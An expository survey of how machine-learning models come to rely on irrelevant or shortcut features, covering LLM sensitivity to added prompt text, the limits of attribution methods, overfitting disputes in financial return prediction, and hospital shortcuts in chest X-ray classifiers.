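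The type of text also mattered. For GPT-5.4, a history of other questions and answers from the same dataset caused larger average changes per question than made-up words, random tokens or web pages did. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that text resembling the task is harder to ignore. But as few as ten tokens of made-up words also changed some answers, so part of the effect may come from sensitivity to any change in the prompt rather than from the content of the added text.

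With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 became almost as stable as GPT-5.5, but raising the effort from medium to high didn't reduce either model's loss on the worst-affected questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang also found that the versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B trained to follow instructions scored higher than the base versions but were less stable. For Gemma, overall accuracy rose from 59% to 79%, but the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions also rose, from 25 to 41 points.

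## Whether explanation methods reveal what a network relies on

Adding a stray sentence to a prompt and comparing the answers tests reliance directly, but the tester has to choose what to add. A doctor or a loan officer usually has only a trained model and its prediction. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) point out that opaque models in medicine and finance make human oversight harder and can hide biases. They also note that the EU's AI Act sets transparency requirements for high-risk systems. Patients and clinicians may also want to know which features a model uses before they trust it, as *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) notes. Attribution methods score every input to a prediction and have had some successes, such as maps that pointed to shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers.

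### What the scores measure

Shi and colleagues tested three common explanation methods in *ChaosMining*. For a model f, gradient saliency is the slope ∂f/∂xⱼ. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by the input's distance from a baseline. Feature ablation is f(x) minus the output with xⱼ set to its baseline. A fourth method, SHAP, reveals the inputs one at a time and fills in the hidden ones with values from other examples. The score of xⱼ is the average change in the output when xⱼ is revealed, taken over all orders.

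All four describe the model's function. None of them uses the true label, so they can't show whether using an input is a mistake.

### A useful input that is unrelated to the label

Suppressor variables make this clear. Suppose the label z is +1 or −1, the first input is the label plus a disturbance η, and the second input is the disturbance alone:

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η.

The best rule is f = x₁ − x₂, which equals z and always gives the right label. But x₂ is independent of the label, so on its own it predicts the label no better than guessing. If η is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3, the sign of x₁ alone gives the right label only 63% of the time.

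When z = 1 and η = −3, the inputs are x₁ = −2 and x₂ = −3. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and ablation both give x₁ a score of −2 and x₂ a score of +3. SHAP gives the same scores if both inputs average zero. So x₂ gets the larger score even though it is unrelated to the label. The scores correctly describe what the model uses, since setting x₂ to zero would change the output from 1 to −2, reversing its sign. But an auditor who deleted x₂ from the model as irrelevant would make its predictions much worse, and a scientist who concluded that x₂ reflects the disease would be wrong.

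Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers that a classifier can give a large weight to a channel unrelated to the label. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. In one of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the second has essentially none, yet the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight. Part of the second channel's larger weight comes from its much smaller variation. If both channels were standardised, its weight would be about 0.4 times that of the first, which is still far from zero.

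Their remedy for linear models is to report the covariance between each input and the model's output instead of the weight. In the example with the disturbance, this gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The covariance is useful for learning about the brain, but it doesn't measure reliance, because an input that the model ignores can still covary with the output, and a suppressor that the model needs, such as x₂, can get a zero.

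Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores that many explanation methods give in a similar problem with two correlated inputs. Gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP, ablation, shuffling and LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction) all gave the suppressor a nonzero score. The few methods that gave it zero, including the covariance method, also use the statistics of the training data. Wilming and colleagues count a nonzero score as a failure because they define an important feature as one statistically associated with the label. But the model does use the suppressor, so a score of zero would mislead someone who wants to measure reliance.

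### When scores disagree with removing an input

The scores can be wrong even as measures of what a network uses. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a hospital token is brighter than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. For a token with brightness 0.9, the gradient is zero because making the token slightly darker doesn't change the output, even though removing the token changes the output from 1 to 0.

Ablation fails in a different case, when either of two features is enough to produce the output. Suppose a network outputs 1 if an image contains at least one of two hospital markers, and 0 otherwise. If an image has both, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so ablation gives both markers a score of zero. SHAP gives each 0.5 if hidden markers count as absent. Blacking out part of an image also creates an unfamiliar picture, and the output may change because of the black patch rather than the missing content.

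Attention weights are an even less direct measure of what a network relies on. They set the weight each part of the input gets in a mixture inside the network, but a part's contribution also depends on the value being weighted. If weights of 0.9 and 0.1 apply to the values 0.01 and 5, the contributions are 0.009 and 0.5, so the part with little attention contributes over 50 times as much. Later layers can also amplify, cancel or discard the result.

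### Tests with planted shortcuts

Researchers can check attribution methods by planting a shortcut and confirming that the model relies on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm reliance, they added the same feature to test images that the model had assigned to other classes. A model counted as a shortcut model only if this switched its prediction to the marked class in more than 85% of cases, and as a normal model only if it did so in fewer than 10%.

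They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map showing only the tag, using a similarity score that is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. All the images in this comparison had a tag:

| Images and method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hands, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hands, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knees, gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
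| Knees, integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but almost as much when the model did not. For the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient maps matched the tag better than those of the model that relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blur.

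Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The shortcut model's median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with explanations but no warning about possible shortcuts. People became less enthusiastic but did not reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV gave it a 2. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names, so the user must already have a possible shortcut in mind.

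In a reply the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones for each planted feature, using simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on explanations from models it had not seen. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98% of the time on the other. On the second dataset, it did about as well with images that had no planted feature and came from unaffected classes.

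The maps therefore contain information about the shortcut that people can't see. This fits the earlier study, in which the maps of the shortcut and normal models were only weakly similar (0.32–0.42) on images without a tag for three of the four methods. But the classifier learned from dozens of models with the same planted feature, and a hospital with one model and an unknown shortcut has no such examples.

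In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested what makes a watermark stand out in these maps. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures. A convolutional network trained on these had an AUC of 0.92 on similar pictures but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals, so it relied on the watermark. They trained other networks with the watermark on half of each class, or with no watermarks.

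All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the image's average score, regardless of how the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in this score, while whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained only 2–3%. The attribution maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

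Part of the reason is that integrated gradients multiplies the slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so bright pixels tend to score highly when the baseline is black. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that bright pixels had low values, the watermark's score usually fell with integrated gradients and two similar methods. The study covers only one type of network and the methods' default settings, but it undermines a common way of finding shortcuts, looking for suspicious objects that the explanation highlights.

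Training a network to produce sensible attribution maps doesn't solve the problem either. Dembinsky and colleagues placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a coloured patch, a matching background or a colour cast as a shortcut to the label. Penalising attribution outside the clothing raised the clothing's share of the attribution score by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Training on copies that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, although it improved the maps less.

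Some results are more favourable, mostly where researchers combined maps from many images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises maps by object and finds shortcuts even when they are rare. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) rank image regions by their importance to each of three models: the one under test, one trained on balanced data and one that predicts the patient's sex. The model under test may be using sex as a shortcut if its ranking is closer to the sex predictor's than the balanced model's ranking is. This method works even if people can't see the relevant features, but someone has to suspect that sex is a shortcut and have the patients' sex on record.

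*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that corrections based on explanations generally worked better than others. The most consistent correction adds altered images to the training data. Clustering the explanation maps to find the affected images worked poorly when features were complex or exceptions were very rare. For time series, *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports finding 79% of planted shortcuts and correctly finding none in 83% of unaffected classes. At those rates, a dataset with one affected class out of ten would produce an average of about 1.5 false alarms and 0.8 correct detections.

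### Explaining a model that barely beats chance

When the signal is weak, an explanation can also be accurate about a model that mostly reflects chance. Take the earlier table with one useful column that explains 1% of the label's variance and 100 useless ones, but with only 500 rows. A least-squares weight has a standard error of about 0.05. The useful column's true weight is 0.1, and the largest estimated weight among the useless columns is typically about 0.14. The useful column gets the largest weight in only about a quarter of samples, so two teams with separate samples would agree on the top column about 6% of the time. A perfect attribution method would reproduce this disagreement. In *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017) list low signal-to-noise ratios, correlated inputs and large numbers of inputs among the reasons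 why weight maps in brain imaging are hard to interpret.

It therefore makes sense to check that a model predicts anything before explaining it. *A multiple hold-out framework for Sparse Partial Least Squares*, for example, omits one method's weights from the main results because that method failed its significance test.

Measures based on error also become very small when the signal is weak. Suppose a model uses only the one useful column. Shuffling that column raises the model's mean squared error from 0.99 to 1.01, so the ratio that Fisher and colleagues call model reliance is just 1.02, although the model relies on nothing else. Detecting the increase takes about 800 test cases. Comparing the model's predictions before and after shuffling is much more informative here, since the two sets of predictions would be completely unrelated.

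### Checks that change the data or the model

Adding noise columns tests whether a real column's score could be due to chance:

1. Make shuffled copies of the real columns, which keep the same scale but lose any link to the label.
2. Retrain the model on the real and shuffled columns together, and score them all.
3. Repeat with new shuffles, new starting weights and, if possible, new rows.
4. Distrust any real column that doesn't consistently outrank the best shuffled one.

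Comparing real columns with a single noise column isn't enough, because a useless real column will score higher than the noise half the time. Even with 100 useless real columns and 100 noise columns, the highest score belongs to a real one half the time. Repeating the comparison on new rows also matters, because a real column that matches the label by chance in the original rows will keep doing so however often the noise changes. This check can expose weight on uninformative inputs, but it won't catch a shortcut, which predicts the label and so easily outscores noise.

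Researchers can test a suspected shortcut by changing only that feature while keeping the model fixed. In tabular data, they can shuffle the feature's column, preferably among similar cases so that the rows stay realistic. In images, they can add the feature as well as remove it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a coloured patch to pictures of dogs, then adds it to pictures of ships and checks whether the network still recognises the ships. For text, Ravuru and Srivastava first screen each cue on real examples that contain it but don't have its usual label. If the model predicts that usual label more often on these examples than when the cue is absent, they then edit the text. Screening takes little effort, but the examples may be unusual in other ways, so the edits provide stronger evidence. Changing one feature at a time can still miss a shortcut if a second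 feature carries the same information.

Hiding the true signal is the best option when testers don't suspect a particular shortcut, because they need to know only where the signal is. Sourget and colleagues did this by blacking out the lungs in chest X-rays. Dembinsky and colleagues subtract a model's accuracy on the shortcut alone from its accuracy on the object alone, so a negative value means that the model is more accurate with the shortcut. Hiding the signal works less well if the signal extends beyond the hidden area or if the shortcut covers the whole image, as a colour cast does. A model might also use the background only when the object is missing.

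Retraining without a feature shows whether a model needs it, which is different from whether the original model used it. If another column contains the same information, accuracy will hardly change. Several runs with different starting weights help to separate the effect from chance, and the tester should compare accuracy on data from the original source and from a new one. The results should look roughly like this if no other column can replace the feature:

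| Feature that the model uses | Outranks noise columns? | Does shuffling it change predictions? | Accuracy after retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative input | Rarely | Yes, in proportion to its weight | The same or slightly better |
| Suppressor | Yes | Yes | Worse, unless its link to the disturbance has changed |
| Shortcut | Yes | Yes | Worse on the original source, often better where the shortcut fails |
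| Core feature | Yes | Yes | Worse on both |

Shuffling a feature's values does not show whether the feature is a shortcut or a core feature. Telling them apart requires either knowing how the data arose or having data from a second source in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

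## Evidence from financial prediction

Finance researchers usually fit a model to returns up to some date and use later returns as the second source of data, to check whether its forecasts hold up. This work has found several kinds of irrelevant feature. Many proposed predictors are uninformative, large models can memorise the noise in a short history, and some patterns are shortcuts that predict returns for decades and then stop.

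### Why returns are a hard case

The label here is the *excess return*, the gain on a stock or an index over a month minus the interest on a safe asset. Its SNR is very low in the statistician's sense, because most of the variation is noise in the label. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) explain in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* that returns in efficient markets move mostly because of news that nobody could forecast. If investors could tell that a price would rise next month, they would buy now and push the price up immediately.

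The history is also short, with only 720 months in sixty years. Suppose a predictor truly explains 0.5% of the variance in the market's monthly return. After sixty years, its t-statistic (the estimated weight divided by its standard error) would typically be 1.9, so it would miss the usual threshold of 2 about half the time. Older data may describe a different economy, and investors who discover a pattern trade on it, which can make it disappear.

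Many researchers also search the same data. Gu and colleagues cite a count of 330 signals for individual stocks in published or circulated papers, and presume that researchers tested many more that failed and never reported them.

A *backtest* applies a trading rule to past data. To keep it *out of sample*, the researcher fits the model only on data from before each forecast, then moves forward in time and repeats. The usual measure of success is the *Sharpe ratio*, the average excess return divided by its standard deviation. Multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 gives an annual one. The annual ratio of a worthless strategy varies by chance, with a standard error of about 1/√T for T years of data, or 0.32 for ten years and 0.18 for thirty.

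### Nine hundred predictors for thirty thousand stocks

Gu and colleagues compared a range of methods on nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016. They used 920 predictors: 94 characteristics of each stock, such as its size and recent returns; the product of each characteristic with each of eight measures of the wider economy; and 74 industry labels. Their benchmark was a linear model with three predictors: size, the ratio of book value to market value, and *momentum*, the stock's return over the recent past.

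| Method | Out-of-sample R² for a stock's monthly return |
|---|---|
| Least squares, three predictors | 0.16% |
| Least squares, all predictors | Far below zero |
| Elastic net (lasso and ridge penalties together) | 0.11% |
| Regression on a few combinations of the predictors | 0.26–0.27% |
| Trees and neural networks | 0.33–0.40% |

Least squares failed as theory predicts it will when the signal is weak and many inputs are useless. Gu and colleagues think many of their predictors are probably flukes that add only noise. Adding penalties brought the R² back above zero, but the elastic net still did worse than a model with three hand-picked predictors. That choice benefited from hindsight, since earlier studies had already found those three to be among the most reliable.

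Networks did best with three hidden layers and got worse with more. The tree methods also produced very small trees, with fewer than six leaves on average. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to the small amount of data and the tiny signal.

All the methods ranked much the same predictors highest: recent price trends, then how easily a stock trades, then how much its price fluctuates. This agreement makes it less likely that the networks relied mainly on noise that only they had memorised. It doesn't rule out a shortcut, because every method learned from the same decades of data.

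### What an R² below 1% is worth

An R² of 0.4% looks negligible next to 100%, but for an investor the better comparison is with the squared Sharpe ratio. Let S be the monthly Sharpe ratio from simply holding an asset. An investor who adjusts the size of the position to a forecast can raise it to about

√((S² + R²) / (1 − R²)).

The S&P 500 index had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.51 in this study, so the monthly ratio S is about 0.147 and S² is about 0.022. An R² of 1% adds almost half the value of S², which raises the annual ratio to about 0.62. When Gu and colleagues combined their forecasts for single stocks into forecasts for the index, much of the noise averaged out. Trees and networks reached an R² of 1.08–1.80%, and timing the index with a network gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.77. The formula gives only 0.70 for an R² of 1.8%, but the difference is well within sampling error.

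The gain over holding the index is uncertain. The two strategies' Sharpe ratios differed by 0.26 over thirty years, and the standard error of that difference would be about 0.18 if their returns had a correlation of 0.5. The results for single stocks are much stronger. Buying the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and betting against the tenth with the lowest gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 when large companies got more weight, compared with 0.61 for the three-predictor model.

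With equal weight on every stock, the network's ratio was 2.45. Equal weighting puts far more money into small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade, so investors may be unable to earn much of the extra profit. Some of the best predictors also change from month to month, so the investor has to trade often. If earning a monthly spread of 3% between the two groups requires replacing every stock each month, the investor must sell and buy on both sides, which makes four trades for each dollar invested. At 0.1% per trade, the costs would take 0.4 percentage points of the 3%, and at 0.5% they would take 2 points.

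The choice of predictors is another reason for caution. An investor in 1990 didn't know which signals would later appear in journals. If researchers published a signal because it worked between 1963 and 2010, a test on the same years is not out of sample for that signal, however carefully the model's weights are fit.

### The claim that larger models predict better

Gu and colleagues had many thousands of monthly observations because they pooled stocks. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) instead predicted the return of the whole US market, which provides only one observation per month. They argued that a model with far more weights than observations predicts returns better than a small one, and that analysts should use the largest model they can compute.

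They started from 15 standard predictors, including interest rates, inflation, the ratio of dividends to prices and last month's return. Their method, *random Fourier features*, turns these into as many new inputs as one likes:

1. Draw 15 random numbers and use them as weights to add up the 15 predictors.
2. Take the sine and the cosine of the result, which gives two features.
3. Repeat with new random numbers until there are up to 12,000 features.
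4. Fit a ridge regression of the market's return on the features, using only the last 12 months.
5. Forecast the next month, buy or sell in proportion to the forecast, then move on a month.

This is a two-layer neural network whose first layer stays random, so training changes only the final weights. With 12 features and 12 months of data, only one set of weights fits exactly, and those weights are usually extreme. With 12,000 features, infinitely many sets fit exactly, and ridge regression with a penalty approaching zero (the *ridgeless* case) picks the one with the smallest weights. Kelly (2025) explains in *The Virtue of Complexity* that adding features gives more solutions to choose from, so the smallest solution gets smaller and the forecasts become less volatile.

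In data from 1926 to 2020, Kelly and colleagues found that performance rose with the number of features. They report an improvement of roughly 0.47 a year over holding the market, with a t-statistic near 3, and their models reduced their holdings before 14 of 15 recessions. The strategy's Sharpe ratio did not exceed the market's. Their claim concerns *alpha*, the part of a strategy's return that its exposure to the market doesn't explain. The *information ratio*, which is alpha divided by the standard deviation of that unexplained part, was about 0.3 in the ridgeless case. Combining the strategy with the market, which had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51, would allow a Sharpe ratio of about 0.59.

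Most of their models had a clearly negative R², which is compatible with the claim. If a forecast always equals k times the predictable part of the return, its R² is (2k − k²) times the best attainable R². If the best R² is 1% and forecasts are five times too large, R² is −15%, yet every trade is in the direction of the predictable part and the Sharpe ratio is the same as with k = 1. Oversized forecasts lower R², but an investor can correct for them by taking smaller positions.

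Improvement with size is weak evidence of a signal, however. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points to a result for ridgeless regression on independent features that contain no signal. When the number of features P is larger than the number of observations T, the error exceeds the unavoidable noise by a fraction 1/(P/T − 1). This excess is 100% with twice as many features as observations, about 11% with ten times as many and 0.1% with a thousand times as many. The larger model improves because its forecasts shrink towards a constant.

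### What the 12,000 features compute

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what the ridgeless model does with its 12 months of data. Its forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 past returns. A past month gets a large weight if the predictors then looked like the predictors now. With very many random features, this similarity is close to

exp(−2d²),

where d is the distance between the two sets of 15 predictors. At d² = 0.1 the similarity is 0.82, and at d² = 1 it is 0.14. The full formula also adjusts for how similar the past months are to each other.

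Most of the predictors change slowly, so the past month most similar to the present is nearly always the latest one. The model therefore gives the most weight to recent returns and buys after the market has risen, which is a momentum rule. When the predictors fluctuate a lot, every past month looks different from the present, so all the weights shrink and the model takes smaller positions. The model seemed to foresee recessions because its positions were small when the predictors were volatile, and calm periods mostly fall outside recessions.

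The same method could learn something from a longer window. With decades of data, it would find earlier periods when dividends and interest rates resembled today's and average the returns that followed, but a twelve-month window contains no such periods.

Nagel tested the explanation with a simple rule that averages the last 12 returns with steadily declining weights, then divides by the recent variance of the predictors. He also ran both methods on two kinds of altered data. In the first, he added a component to the returns that made them tend to reverse. In the second, he kept the returns but randomly flipped the sign of each month's surprise in each predictor. This destroys much of the information about returns in the predictors but leaves them as persistent and volatile as before.

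| Information ratio | Real data | Returns that reverse | Scrambled predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 random features | 0.26 | −0.19 | 0.23 |
| Simple momentum rule | 0.39 | −0.43 | 0.39 |

When the returns were altered to show reversal instead of momentum, the complex model still traded on momentum and lost money. It performed almost as well with scrambled predictors as with real ones. Controlling for the simple rule reduced its alpha on the real data by about two thirds, leaving a t-statistic of 0.9. Both strategies made almost all their gains before the 1970s.

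These direct tests of reliance show that the model barely used the economic content of its predictors. It used them mostly as measures of how recent each month was and how calm the period had been. If momentum in the market index ended in the 1970s, the model's rule was also a shortcut, which scored well in the backtest because the total includes the early decades.

The scrambled predictors still had their real pattern of calm and volatile periods, which might predict returns by itself. In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) ran their own test with artificial predictors, and the performance disappeared. According to Nagel, they had given the artificial predictors constant volatility, which removes the volatility timing. Together, the two tests suggest that performance depends on the predictors' volatility and hardly at all on their direction.

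### Where the dispute stands

Brown (2025), in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*, counted at least six papers challenging the result by August 2025. Nagel summarises several of them. Berk objected that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 draws of the random numbers, which no single investor could have earned. Buncic found that the benefit of complexity disappears if one averages the forecasts across draws before measuring performance. Fallahgoul derived limits on learning and concluded that 12 months are too few to learn complicated relationships.

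Cartea, Jin and Shi showed that measurement errors in the predictors can limit the virtue of complexity. Such errors easily disturb random Fourier features, because each feature is the sine of a sum of all 15 predictors. If each predictor has an independent error whose variance is 1% of the predictor's own, the part of a typical feature that reflects the true values shrinks to about 74% of its size. If the error variance is 5%, that part shrinks to about 22%.

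Kelly and Malamud replied in July 2025 (revised that November) that these challenges have little bearing on the original theory or findings. Against Buncic, they argue that averaging the forecasts of many small models produces an ensemble that is itself a complex model. They also object that Nagel built his momentum rule after seeing their results. This objection matters for whether an investor in 1935 would have known the rule, but much less for what the model computes.

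Guo and colleagues avoided the objection by using an older benchmark, the plain average of the last 12 returns. They also added an *intercept*, which the original study had left out. This is a constant term that lets the model forecast the average return without using any predictor. They then repeated the analysis with 12,000 features and the penalty that had given the highest Sharpe ratio in the original study.

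| t-statistic of alpha | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 12 returns | 3.00 | 0.93 |
| 12,000 random features | 3.32 | 0.92 |
| The same features, after allowing for the 12-month average | 1.32 | 0.04 |

Over the whole period, the returns of the complex strategy had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the simple average. Replacing the predictors with randomly chosen stretches from other dates did not significantly change the Sharpe ratio. When Guo and colleagues used the data to set the penalty each month, the、penalty was set in 48% of months to the largest value allowed, which turns off the predictors altogether.

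They conclude that the standard predictors contain no real signal, but their results support a narrower conclusion. Their R² values are close to zero, but the comparison is with the 12-month average, which is a poor forecast. If returns were independent, sampling error would give the 12-month average an R² of about −8% against the long-run average. In the original setup without an intercept, a t-statistic of 1.8 remained after allowing for the 12-month average. Even 90 years of data are too few to show whether a small advantage remains, since an information ratio of 0.1 needs about 400 years to produce a typical t-statistic of 2.

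The defenders now rely partly on the argument that finite samples hide predictability. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, derive a lower bound on the gap between a model's measured fit and the true predictability of returns, and find that the gap is large. The earlier least-squares example had such a gap, with a true R² of 1% and a measured R² of −1%. But predictability that nobody can learn from the available history doesn't help an investor, and its existence doesn't show that a particular large model has found it.

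Other tests of the claim have also had mixed results. In *Virtue or Mirage?*, Kılıç (2026) tested random features on eight major currency pairs against the dollar. An earlier abstract of the paper reports only modest gains in limited circumstances, such as very small samples. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) studies stock portfolios and compares the ridgeless solution with a sparse one like the lasso's. With 180 months of data, the sparse solution did better only with more than 1,000 features per month. This fits the theory that selecting features can work better than shrinking them all, though it is surprising that so many features were needed.

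By late 2026, the original market-timing result is mostly unconvincing as evidence of learning, but the general idea that large models can help remains plausible. Nagel accepts that there are sound reasons to expect large models to help with proper shrinkage, and he finds related work on individual stocks more convincing. In that work, the Sharpe ratio was higher with 360 months of training data than with 12, as it should be if the model learns from the data. In the market-timing study, longer windows made performance worse. Short windows could also perform better because relationships in the data change over time, but 12 months would still be very little data to learn from.

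### The best of many worthless strategies

A backtest may also look good because the researcher tried many strategies and picked the best. The table gives the average annual Sharpe ratio of the best backtest when the strategies are independent and each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero.

| Strategies tried | 5 years of data | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
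| 100 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.02 | 0.59 |

The best of 100 worthless strategies tested over ten years has a higher Sharpe ratio than the S&P 500 did in the study by Gu and colleagues, but its expected Sharpe ratio on new data is zero. Real searches usually try variants of one idea. Because the variants' results are correlated, 1,000 of them may be equivalent to only a few dozen independent tries. But a search can also involve many people who each ran one honest test.

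David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed the *deflated Sharpe ratio* to correct for searching over many strategies. It starts with the observed Sharpe ratio, subtracts the ratio expected from the best of the same number of worthless strategies, divides by the standard error and converts the result into a probability. For example, a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 over ten years is 3.2 standard errors above zero, which gives a probability of 99.9% if only one strategy was tried. If it was the best of 100, it is only about 0.65 standard errors above the 0.79 expected from luck, and the probability falls to 74%. The full version also allows for lopsided returns and rare large losses. The correction requires an accurate count of the strategies tried, including abandoned ones, which published studies rarely provide.

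The *probability of backtest overfitting* instead uses the results of all the strategies that a researcher tried. The researcher divides the history into, say, 16 blocks, picks eight of them, finds the strategy that did best in those eight, and checks how it ranks in the other eight. The researcher repeats this for all 12,870 ways to choose the blocks. The measure is the share of them in which the chosen strategy then ranks in the bottom half. It is about 50% on average for worthless strategies and close to zero if one strategy is truly better.

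Guo and colleagues apply a similar correction to the complexity dispute. With a 120-month window and a small penalty, the random features had a significant alpha even after allowing for the historical average. But an investor wouldn't have known which penalty to use, and the researchers had tried three window lengths. With a penalty chosen from past data, the t-statistic was 1.90, which ranked only at the 62nd percentile of results from models with randomly resampled predictors across the three windows.

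### Leaks from the future

Neither correction for searching detects *leakage*, in which a backtest uses information that was not available at the time. A strategy that benefits from a leak does well in every block of the history. Choosing a penalty by its performance over the whole sample is a mild form of leakage. Using company accounts is worse if the database stores corrected figures under the date of the original report. Testing on a list of today's largest companies is also worse, since a firm is on the list partly because its shares rose.

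Data preparation can create a false signal even when it looks harmless. Kelly and colleagues divided each return by the standard deviation of the previous 12 months' returns before forecasting it. This step uses only past data, but Nagel found that it can make returns look predictable when they aren't. Leaving it out lowered the t-statistic of the ridgeless model's alpha from 2.8 to 2.4. The bias is small, but it matters because most effects in this field are small too.

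Pretrained models make leakage harder to prevent. If a language model was trained on text up to 2025, that text may describe how a company fared in 2020, so the model's "forecast" for 2020 could be memorized. The company's name is then a shortcut feature that works in the backtest but fails for next year. Researchers can test for this by replacing names and dates with neutral labels and measuring how much the forecasts change, although a distinctive product or crisis may still identify the company. A cleaner test uses only returns from after the end of the training data, but little such data exists for a new model. Foundation models pretrained on large collections of price histories raise the same concern. Their users need to know which markets and dates the collection covered, since a market crash in the test period may also appear in the training data through the prices of a related stock.

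### What to infer from a good backtest

How much confidence a backtest justifies depends on how often such strategies work. Suppose one strategy in 20 has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and the rest have a true ratio of zero. If a strategy then achieves a ratio of 1.0 in a ten-year backtest, the chance that its true ratio is 0.5 rises from 5% to about 69%. Its expected future ratio is still only about 0.35, before costs. If only one strategy in 200 works, the chance is about 18% and the expected ratio is about 0.09.

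The complexity dispute suggests three easy checks. A user can compare the model with a simple rule such as the 12-month average, rerun it on scrambled predictors, and examine its results for the most recent decades separately. A model that passes is more likely to have found useful information in its predictors. If it fails, its profits may still have been real, but the user could have earned them with the simple rule and should instead judge whether that rule will keep working.

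Live results are the only test that earlier searches or data leaks cannot have influenced, but the test takes longer when the claimed Sharpe ratio is lower. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.35 typically reaches a t-statistic of 2 in a little over two years. A strategy with a ratio of 0.5 typically takes 16 years, and the relationship that the model learned may change in that time.

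## Evidence from clinical prediction

Medical researchers can test a network on data from another hospital, where the scanners, patients and staff habits differ. This test has exposed many shortcuts that a random split of one hospital's data would hide, but it misses shortcuts that work at both hospitals. Shortcuts have been the main problem in X-rays and patient records, but measurement noise may matter more in brain scans, where the signal is often weak.

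### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's network. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of the gap arose because Mount Sinai's labels also counted cases where a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The researchers trained one neural network on the NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai's and one on both sets together.

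| AUC of a network trained at | New patients from the training source | The other training institution | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The AUC of 0.931 is misleading even for the two institutions that supplied the training data. The same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, about as well as the networks trained at a single institution. If one picks a sick and a healthy patient at random from the combined data, the sick one comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH about 73% of the time, and recognising the hospital is then enough to rank the pair correctly. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

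The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore doesn't show that pooling the data made the network worse at finding pneumonia. In Indiana, the pooled network scored higher than the other two networks, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so all the scores there are uncertain.

To isolate the shortcut, Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. They held the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the institutions.

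| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | At the NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
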